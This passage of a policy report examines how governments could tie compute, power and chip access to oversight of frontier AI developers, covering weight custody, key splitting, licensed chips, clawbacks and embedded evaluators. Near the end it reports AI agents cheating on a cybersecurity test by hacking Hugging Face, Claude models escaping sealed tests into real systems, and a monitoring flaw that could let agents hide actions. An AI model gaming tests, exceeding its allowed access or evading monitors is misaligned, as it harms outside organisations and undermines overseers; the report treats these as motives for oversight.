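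*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked this more directly by looking for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less training compute. It found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because so few models could be compared. The table adds a 16-fold yearly reduction as a hypothetical faster case within that range.

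| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Basis | Advantage if R = 10 | Advantage if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Top of the Safety Report's range | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Median of the direct comparisons | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16 | Hypothetical | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Making a facility ten times as large extends its advantage by the same amount whatever its starting size, about 2.1 years if outside developers catch up at a rate of 3-fold a year. Extending the advantage this way is therefore expensive. The advantage also ends sooner if outside developers keep replacing their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, so a developer with a fixed budget would catch up at a combined rate of 3.9-fold a year rather than 3-fold. An advantage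 of 100 to 1 would then last 3.4 years instead of 4.2.

A single value of g can mislead, because better methods don't help everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older designs for language models with newer ones. For very small models, all the improvements it tested combined made training only about 8 times as efficient. For the much larger training runs of 2023, it estimated that switching from a design called the LSTM to the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. An outsider with little compute may therefore take longer to catch up than the formula predicts. That switch also accounted for most of the measured progress, so g may stay low for years and then jump.

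Kimi K2.5 arrived much sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, and that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵. If g is 3, an 11-fold advantage should last 2.2 years. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5, which would require g to be about 170. That figure is unreliable because Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Distillation, which the formula leaves out, may also have helped Moonshot. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American ones with far less compute.

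The lag between the best closed models and the best published ones reflects all these influences together. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at four months by May 2026. Two narrower measures showed longer lags: six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September.

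*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. But testers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose software errors can lower the scores and so exaggerate the lag. Even an overall lag of eight months, rather than four, would be shorter than every period in the table. A government should not expect a facility to keep a particular ability exclusive for several years just because it has more chips.

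### A facility that moves with the frontier

The formula gives how long one advantage lasts, but a facility can keep creating new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a facility and the best outside supply both grew at that rate, R would stay constant, and every new model would have the same head start over its imitators. A developer competing to sell the best model would have to return to the facility for each generation.

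Keeping a facility at the frontier would be costly. If computing per dollar improves only 1.3-fold a year, a fivefold annual increase in compute requires spending to grow almost fourfold each year, reaching about 57 times its initial level after three years. European governments are struggling to finance the first gigafactories. A facility could keep up for long only if private customers paid for most of its growth, which would give them more say over its rules.

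Renewing the head start also protects some aims better than others. A developer wants to stay ahead of rivals, so a continually renewed head start is a good reason to keep using the facility. A government worried about a specific danger, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, cares about when that ability becomes available to everyone, which could happen while the facility still leads the world. The head start would give officials time to prepare defences, provided that someone had tested the model inside the facility and told them what it could do.

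### Keeping the weights inside

Several remedies are meant to let people use a model without being able to copy it. They can be combined, and they differ in what they leave the developer with.

| Remedy | What the developer keeps | What others can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Custody with metered serving | Ownership, income, and knowledge of how it trained the model | The service, immediately or when a quota runs out |
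| Split control of keys | A say over where the model is loaded, if it holds a share of the key | Permission to load the model again |
| Confidential computing | Weights that the owner of the machines cannot read | The key, for any machine that fails a check |
| Chips that need a licence | The chips, and any basic uses that the rules always allow | Permission to run other jobs, once the licence expires |

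Under *custody*, the weights stay in the governed facility and everyone uses the model through that facility. AI companies already serve most of their customers this way, answering their questions without giving them the weights, and the technology is mature. Applying the same limit to the developer's own staff would be unusual. They normally need close access to the weights to study and improve a model, and they would have to do this inside the facility, which would slow that work somewhat.

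The operator can also meter the service. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, has overseers periodically sign a licence with a budget and an expiry date. On-site equipment counts each use against the budget and stops the service at the limit, without contacting the overseers. The budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations, running time or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If a government licensed a trillion tokens for three months and then refused to renew the licence, the service would end when the tokens or the three months ran out. A developer with a copy of the weights could avoid this by moving to another data centre.

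Custody has to start before training, since a developer that hands over its weights later may have kept a copy. Even if it does, the developer's engineers will remember how they trained the model, so they could repeat the work outside custody once they had enough compute.

Custody does not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the facility exists to provide. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to people linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. Many honest customers use a model that much. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the campaign collected about 115 gigabytes of text, at an average of 30 kilobytes a second. The Diffusion Rule would have required a narrow interface to a terabyte of weights only if the connection was more than twice that fast, and a narrow interface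 would still have let these answers through.

Operators can make distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information about suspicious activity with one another, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers would also give worse results to honest customers suspected by mistake. A facility with a few known customers could check them more closely than a public service can, but it would earn less from the model.

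### Dividing the key

An operator can encrypt the weights and divide the key so that no single party can unlock them. For example, if the key is 7, the operator can use the line y = 7 + 5x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The developer gets the point (1, 12) on that line, the operator keeps (2, 17) and the government gets (3, 22). Any two of them can combine their points to redraw the line and find the 7. One party alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

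A scheme that needs k shares out of n still protects the weights if k − 1 holders are dishonest, and still works if n − k of them refuse to help. When two of three shares are needed, no single party can steal the model or block its use, but the operator and the government could together unlock it against the developer's wishes. Requiring all three shares would let the developer prevent this, but would also let each of the others block the model's use.

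Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between countries, in which chips would accept new rules, or start certain large training runs, only with signatures from several states. A small country might trust such a system more than a promise from one powerful supplier.

The mathematics is decades old and reliable, but the scheme is vulnerable when the parties use the key. If they combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can keep the whole key and copy the weights. Refusing to provide a share also has no effect on a running model until the operator next has to load the weights, for instance after a restart.

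### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* deals with that weak point by combining the shares and decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware. A chip sends a signed statement that identifies it and the software it is running. The key holders check this statement against an approved list and, if it matches, send the key in a form that only this chip can read. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, and only the model's answers leave. The owner of the building never sees the weights, so the developer can host its model there without trusting the staff.

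The same method can make testing less intrusive. An evaluator could run secret tests on a secret model, with the hardware releasing only the score. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have already built a prototype. Developers would expect to lose less from outside inspection, because officials could learn what a model can do without obtaining it.

Companies already sell confidential computing, but a large model is harder to protect than a small program. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the versions for AI chips did not yet cover jobs that ran on several chips at once, as the largest models do. They added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would cover them. Nvidia now advertises protection across a whole rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips.

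Physical attack remains the main worry. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study by the US think tank CNAS, warns that commercial products are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. Guards and cameras at a governed facility can keep outsiders away from the machines, but they offer no protection if the host is the attacker, such as a foreign government that has seized the data centre.

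Protected hardware also cannot determine a user's purpose. A chip might confirm that a certain model searched a program for security flaws, but not whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

### Chips that need renewed permission

A government could also build its conditions into the chips. Petrie and colleagues describe one such design, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG). A second processor sits between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and can inspect and block what goes in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

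The second processor can require a licence that expires, perhaps every few months. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block a shutdown signal. With an expiring licence, the owner needs renewals to keep the chip running, much as a reactor operator needs fuel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that a chip could check its licence offline, and that someone could deliver the renewal by hand to an isolated site.

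These chips could also hold weights in custody outside the original facility. One device would encrypt a model so that only certain other devices could decrypt it, and those devices would transmit it only in that encrypted form. A developer could then serve its model in many countries without giving anyone there a usable copy.

The full design does not exist yet. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could make such mechanisms secure enough within 18 months to four years. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cited a low readiness rating for mechanisms built into chips, with no working prototypes. Some parts do exist, such as the counters in Nvidia's H100 that record how many operations the chip performs.

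Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that adding the new parts to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is about as long as the most durable advantage in the table of g, or longer. Meanwhile, every developer's outside option would still include chips without the new parts.

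New firmware, the basic software built into a device, could add a simpler licence check to existing chips much sooner. But an attacker with physical access can sometimes trick a chip into accepting unauthorised firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each future chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one.

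Developers would also have to pay for the extra parts. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of more than 1–2% would normally be a significant burden, though developers might bear 5% to satisfy a regulation. At IFP's figure of $45,000 per chip, a 2% increase is $900 a chip, or about $1.3 billion for a gigawatt. By the same figures, a developer gains that much when its power arrives a month early. A government that offers faster connections could therefore compensate developers for the extra parts quite easily. The risk that officials might not renew a licence would probably cost a developer far more than the parts.

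American lawmakers have so far focused on finding chips rather than stopping them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a signal and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, engineers have demonstrated this on H100s.

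The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The chip measure would show where a smuggled chip had gone but would not disable it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the measure's sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. The chip industry's trade association has called the milder bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Foster says Nvidia privately told him that it could meet them.

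Even perfect licensing would leave gaps. A state that can make its own chips can leave out the second processor. Someone who already has an unprotected copy of a model can run it on older hardware, and distilling a model requires only the model's answers.

### What a recipient keeps if it leaves

These remedies matter most when the recipient is another country, because countries are harder to sue than firms. Under O'Keefe's demanding standard for Chips for Peace, shared benefits must strengthen the recipient and also be "robust to their defection". He means that a country should not be able to leave with computing power and weights that then undermine the agreement's limits on dangerous AI.

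Remote access to a model meets this standard, but ordinary exported chips and copied weights do not, because a recipient that leaves the arrangement keeps them. It also keeps any cash it received, but money already spent on hospitals does not help anyone train a dangerous model.

The standard conflicts with recipients' wish for a service that nobody can cut off the way Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy's. A country offered only remote access has good reason to keep looking for chips of its own.

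Petrie and colleagues describe a possible compromise they call "irrevocable private black box access". A developer's model would run on protected chips under another state's control. That state could use the model privately for as long as the chips lasted, and the developer could not switch it off. But the state could not copy the weights, alter the model or remove its safeguards. If the state broke the agreement, it would keep the model it had but lose access to new ones.

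By promising to let a country keep a model, the supplier would give up less than it seems. If published models catch up in four to eight months, a country that defects could soon download one just as good. The promise would still be valuable to the country, because its hospitals and tax office could rely on the service during a dispute.

It would also carry risks for the supplier. A hostile government would have years to try to break open the chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that a permission nobody can revoke is hard to correct, so a loophole in the original rules might be permanent. The supplier would want to start with models whose loss it could tolerate.

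### Depending on a facility for training or for serving

A developer is easiest to influence while it is training a model, because few places can provide enough chips for a frontier run. Officials could inspect the work, test early versions and refuse to continue the run. But this influence lasts only months if the developer can take the weights away when training ends.

Serving a model creates a longer dependence than training it. By the earlier estimate, 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the model needed the same 20,000 chips to answer users for three years, serving would take more than seven times as many chip-hours as training. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Guaranteed capacity to serve a popular model could therefore become one of the most attractive benefits a government can offer.

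A developer can replace serving capacity more easily than training capacity, though. A training run usually needs fast connections between all its chips, but a developer can split its users among many smaller data centres, each with its own copy of the model. If one government tightens its rules, the developer can move the users served there to other sites. Serving therefore gives a government lasting influence only if the weights cannot move. To ensure that, the government would have to agree with the developer on custody of the weights before training began, when the developer needed the government's chips most.

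Such an offer would suit a company that sells access to a closed model. It already keeps its weights away from customers, and it has to rent or build serving capacity anyway. Custody would restrict which data centres it could use and how its engineers could work, but would leave its business intact. A government could compensate it with reserved capacity, stronger security and a fixed price for several years.

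### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that intends to publish its weights would have to abandon that plan to accept custody. Companies publish models to win users, attract researchers or weaken competitors that charge for access, and custody would prevent all of these. In the participation condition, such a developer's loss from custody is almost the entire value of its release. Reserved serving capacity is also worth little to it, because other people will run the model on their own chips.

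A developer can also manage with less outside compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 on about a tenth of the estimated compute. Developers like Moonshot may want a large facility for their next model, but they will weigh any conditions on its use against what they can achieve on rented chips. Public funding sometimes also gives developers a reason to refuse such conditions, as in the EU's planned competitions for "open-frontier" models.

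A government might ask for temporary custody instead. The developer would train in the facility, leave the weights there for three months while independent testers examined them, and then publish. Published models are about four months behind the closed frontier, so the wait would extend the gap to seven months, and a rival that skipped the tests might release a better model first. The government would have to offer enough extra compute to make up for the delay. It would also have to decide in advance what happens if the testers find something dangerous. If officials can forbid publication, the developer risks losing the whole value of its work and will ask for much more in return. Even without that power, officials can use the test results to warn hospitals, software companies and the police about the danger before the model is published.

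## Who runs the facility, and whether each side can rely on the other

A developer and the government or facility operator it deals with do their parts at different times, so whoever goes first takes a risk. A developer that leaves its weights in a governed facility for three months of testing has to trust the operator to release them afterwards. If a government builds a power line for a developer, it is relying on the developer to keep following the rules once the line is live.

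### What each side fears

Developers have reason to fear what economists call *hold-up*, in which one partner worsens the terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take elsewhere. A firm can move chips to another building, at some cost, but not a power plant. At Paducah, roughly $30 billion of the planned spending is for things other than equipment, and most of these will stay in Kentucky whatever the government does. Brookfield and NextEra bear most of that risk. An AI developer renting space there would have less money tied up in the site but could lose months of training if it had to leave.

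Once a developer depends on a site, officials could raise the rent, demand political changes to a model, or close the facility during a dispute. They could also learn trade secrets. An inspector who watches a training run may later work for a rival, and a government that sees several companies' methods might pass them to a company it favours.

The US government has already changed its terms quickly. President Trump revoked Order 14141 just over six months after President Biden signed it, and officials abandoned the Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply. Both changes removed conditions, but a later president could add some just as fast. The chipmaker Intel had planned its factories around grants, but in August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion in awards that Intel had not yet received into a stake of about 10% in the company.

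A contract protects a developer better than an executive order does. In the 1980s US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress ended those rules in 1989, and some of the banks became insolvent. In 1996 the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Winstar* that the government owed damages for breaking its contracts. But the banks waited years for that decision, and damages would not make up for the time an AI developer had lost to its rivals.

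Governments may also be unable to rely on developers. Once a developer has a permit and a working power line, it can let its security slip or threaten to leave unless officials relax the rules. Pike County's proposed terms would give it some protection against an early departure, because the company would owe $120 million whether or not any building was running.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on a developer's security over two years. The security costs $70 million to install in the first year and $10 million to maintain in the second. The table shows four ways to pay, in millions of dollars, assuming that inspectors notice any lapse and that the government keeps its word.

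| Payments | What the developer does | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on signing | Skips security in both years | 100 |
| 100 after the first year's inspection | Installs security, then stops maintaining it | 30 |
| 50 after each year's inspection | Installs and maintains security | 20 |
| 75 after the first inspection, 25 after the second | Installs and maintains security | 20 |

The government spends 100 under each of three payment schedules. If it pays on signing, it gets no security, because the developer keeps the money whatever the developer does. If it pays once, after the first inspection, it gets one year of security, and if it pays in both years, it gets two. Power lines and permits are like the single payments, while computing time can work like the yearly ones.

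But the equal payments expose the developer to hold-up. After the first year it has spent 70 and received 50. The government could then cut the second payment from 50 to 11. The developer would still maintain its security, because 11 is more than the 10 that maintenance costs, and would end up 19 worse off than if it had refused the offer. A developer that expects this will refuse. One that expects either the full 50 or nothing should join only if it puts the chance of full payment above 50%.

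Paying 75 in the first year and 25 in the second solves most of this problem. The developer recovers its installation cost in the first year, so it still gains 6 even if the second payment falls to 11. The government also holds back enough to give the developer a reason to keep up maintenance in the second year. Skipping it would save the developer 10 but risk losing 25, so inspectors need to catch lapses only a little more than 40% of the time.

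Each payment to the developer should be worth somewhat more than the cost of complying until the next one. This is hard to arrange when the incentive is electricity. Officials could renew a site's power supply a year at a time, but a bank would hesitate to finance a data centre that might lose its power next year. Officials could instead guarantee power to buildings that are already running and make only the supply for expansion conditional on compliance.

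### Four possible operators

How far a developer fears these risks depends on who runs the facility.

| Operator | Why users might trust it | Secrecy | Power to stop a workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | It answers to an elected government, though foreign users may distrust it | Strong against spies, but officials may see a firm's methods | Fast, on one government's order |
| Regulated private cloud | It needs to keep its customers | Few officials inside, but the operator may build rival models | Fast, though the operator loses revenue |
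| Group of allied states | No member decides alone | More governments have access, so leaks are more likely | Depends on the voting rules |
| International body | Many countries have a say | Hardest, because rival states may be members | Slow, and the host country could resist |

A national agency is the simplest choice for a government that wants to be able to stop a run. It is also the operator most likely to impose political conditions, especially if the same government buys the models and writes the rules.

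A regulated cloud company would run the machines under a licence that required it to protect model weights and obey lawful orders to stop a job. Its contracts would give developers some protection from officials. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to AI developers and also build their own models, so a developer might fear its cloud provider more than the government.

If allied states run the facility, whether each side can rely on it depends largely on how many votes it takes to stop a run. If any one of seven governments can do so, a political dispute in any of those countries could interrupt the developer's work. Requiring all seven to agree would let a single member with a commercial stake in the model keep a dangerous run going. The host country also has power beyond its vote, because it controls the police outside the building.

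No close precedent exists for an international operator. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but does not run them and cannot shut them down. If its board finds a violation, the board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto. The international AI agency that Belfield proposes would not run the machines either.

### A joint project or a national one

Belfield proposes that a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies carry out the largest training runs. The partners would share the cost of a very large cluster with strict security. He expects the infrastructure for frontier training to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and possibly trillions, which is more than almost any company could afford. He rules out a joint project with China because of the risk of espionage and the military value of the technology.

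Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Partner countries joined at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. Their level determined how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how soon they got aircraft. The benefits were therefore graduated, though partners earned them mainly with money. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. It also leaves buyers dependent on American parts and software. In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister cited doubts about American predictability when asked whether his country would buy it.

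Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first on security, and the private project on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says experts have not agreed on these questions. The allied project's low feasibility also matters more than a single rank suggests, because the project has to start before it can have any of the other advantages.

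Companies would have to want to join. Belfield considers access to advanced chips the main incentive. Barnett and Scher list several ways to draw firms into a US national project: help with security, payment, less bureaucracy and computing power. The government can renew security help and computing power every few months and withhold them from a firm that breaks the rules. Relief from bureaucracy often comes as a permit, which is harder to take back.

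The offer may also become less voluntary over time. Belfield would begin with a pilot, expand it if it worked, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. A firm could refuse to join the pilot and carry on as before, but if it refused after its rivals had joined, the project might have first claim on the chips the firm needed.

Barnett and Scher do not recommend a national project. They think it would do well at keeping AI from terrorists and other malicious users, but would carry a high risk of war, loss of control of the AI, and permanent authoritarian rule.

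### Guarding against concentrated power

If one project trains all the most capable models, the people in charge of it decide what those models are for and who may use them. Belfield warns that a government could misuse a national project to weaken democracy. For example, an elected leader might use advanced models to monitor opponents or manipulate voters, and no rival developer could offer anyone else a comparable system.

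His main safeguard is to include several democratic governments, so that one country's leaders cannot act alone. Chips that require every government's signature to start a frontier training run could enforce this, but the hardware is still immature. The partners would also need a similar rule for running the finished model, because a veto over training would not stop the host country from using it for its own purposes.

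A law could also divide the work within a project, so that one organisation runs the machines, another approves training runs and a third holds part of the key to the weights. Courts and legislators could have access to a tamper-proof record of who used the model and for what. Dividing the work helps protect citizens from their own government, but each division slows decisions and gives more people access to secrets, which makes it somewhat easier for foreign governments to spy on the project.

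Governments could instead keep several developers in business and govern each facility separately. That would avoid a single centre of power but bring back the race between firms.

### What inspectors need to check

Before either side can rely on the other's promises about a facility, it has to check where the chips are, how much computing they do, what kind of work they do, and how well the site protects the model weights. A developer will object to any check that exposes its methods.

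Location is the easiest thing to verify. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with a register, and timed signals can confirm roughly where a chip is. Neither method requires looking at any data.

An auditor can work out the most computing a site could have done from its number of chips and its power use. Belfield describes a way to check whether chips are busy, based on work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. The auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is occupied with other work may fail to answer in time. This tests whether a chip is in use without revealing anything about the job. If the operator has declared a group of chips idle but is secretly using 10% of them, a test of 30 chips has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one busy chip.

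It is hard to find out what a busy chip is doing. During training, large groups of chips constantly exchange data, while chips that serve a model work in smaller groups. An inspector could look for this difference by measuring the traffic between machines without reading it. But companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results. These attempts look like serving, so traffic alone may not show whether the chips are training a model or serving one. Protected hardware might confirm which approved program a chip is running, once it works reliably across a large cluster.

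Security is the hardest to verify, because inspectors want to know whether a future attack would fail. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3, the security level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Test attacks can expose weaknesses, but a few failed attacks are weak evidence that a site is secure. If one in five attacks of a certain kind would succeed, the site still has a 33% chance of withstanding all five in a test.

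### Taking a benefit back

When inspectors find a violation, the government needs a response the developer takes seriously. One option is a *clawback*, a right to recover a benefit already paid. In the two-year example, a developer that received 100 on signing could save 80 by ignoring security. A clawback of the full 100 would deter it only if the chance of both catching it and recovering the money exceeded 80%. If inspectors catch 90% of violators and the government recovers the money from 80% of those, the chance is 72%, which is too low.

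The government could raise that chance by holding a deposit. American coal-mine operators must post a bond before they start digging, so that money is available to restore the land if they go bankrupt. If an AI developer's deposit made recovery certain, the 90% detection rate would be enough.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows how to write such terms. If a chipmaker misses the agreed dates for starting or finishing a factory, the Commerce Department can recover the grant progressively, up to the full amount. For ten years, the company may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China and certain other countries. Under the department's 2023 rules, raising an existing factory's capacity by more than 5% generally counts as a significant expansion. The company must report planned deals that might break this rule. If the department objects, the company must prove within 45 days that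 it has dropped the deal or repay the whole grant. It must also repay the whole grant if it knowingly shares sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations.

These terms work because officials can observe most violations, such as a factory being finished late or with less capacity than promised. "Adequate security for model weights" is a much vaguer standard, and a developer that might owe billions would dispute every finding.

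The government can also give up its powers over a company. When it took its stake in Intel, it agreed to cancel the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid the company. A government that has invested in a firm, or needs its factory to open, may be reluctant to punish it.

Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe, because officials who could only close the whole site would probably overlook most violations. An operator at a governed facility could first give a developer 30 days to fix a problem, then reduce its computing time, and then suspend new training runs. It would stop serving the model only as a last resort, because hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong would also lose the service.

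The developer needs protection from false accusations. An independent panel could review a suspension within days, and if it sided with the developer, the operator could extend the developer's time on the facility. In an emergency, officials could stop the run first and argue about compensation afterwards.

### Overseers inside the developer's own facility

A developer can also accept outside oversight without moving its work to an external facility. *Embedded evaluators* are experts from other organisations who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Many risks, however, depend on how a company uses its models internally. With embedded evaluators, the developer keeps its machines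 and avoids hold-up over a site, so it should give up much less than it would by moving.

Companies embraced the idea after several alarming incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks autonomously, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from tests that were meant to be sealed and entered other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A facility that strictly controlled every internet connection might have prevented these incidents, whereas defences against foreign spies would not have.

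Three outside researchers spent six days on site examining OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The three had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

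On 12 September Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this sort of business tie.

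### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

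- controls that monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. It offers companies no land, power or computing time in return, but they may avoid stricter rules. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took the accord as a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

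On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They should have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. It is therefore too early to judge whether they have kept the agreement.

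Other parts of government have more power to compel AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them and can demand documents and testimony. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has gone further towards its pledge than OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

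An earlier METR review, separate from this programme, shows the value and limits of such work. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The public would have had trouble learning this otherwise. But Anthropic redacted many of the details. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said these details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

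METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested a similar arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not confirmed this.

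On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for models that secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Assess alignment (whether models do as their developers intend) and monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed for alignment work |
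| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, with no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

This falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes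 the choice of assessors but suspects that OpenAI is replacing Altman's pledge with the accord's weaker terms.

The companies worry that their secrets will leak, much as they would in a government facility. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that they feared evaluators would take information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from serving at two companies at once. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

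Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Embedded evaluators give outsiders a view of a developer's work but, so far, no power to stop it. The developer decides how long they stay and can decline to renew their access after a critical report, so evaluators who want to return have a reason to soften their criticism. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate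 serious problems.

Transluce has secured one useful protection. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A government could build on this by releasing each quarter's computing time, or the next stage of a power connection, only after evaluators confirmed that they had received the access they needed. Evaluators could confirm this without revealing secrets, and a developer that shut them out would risk losing the computing time or power. Someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the evaluators, because the developer could otherwise hire ones that asked for less access.
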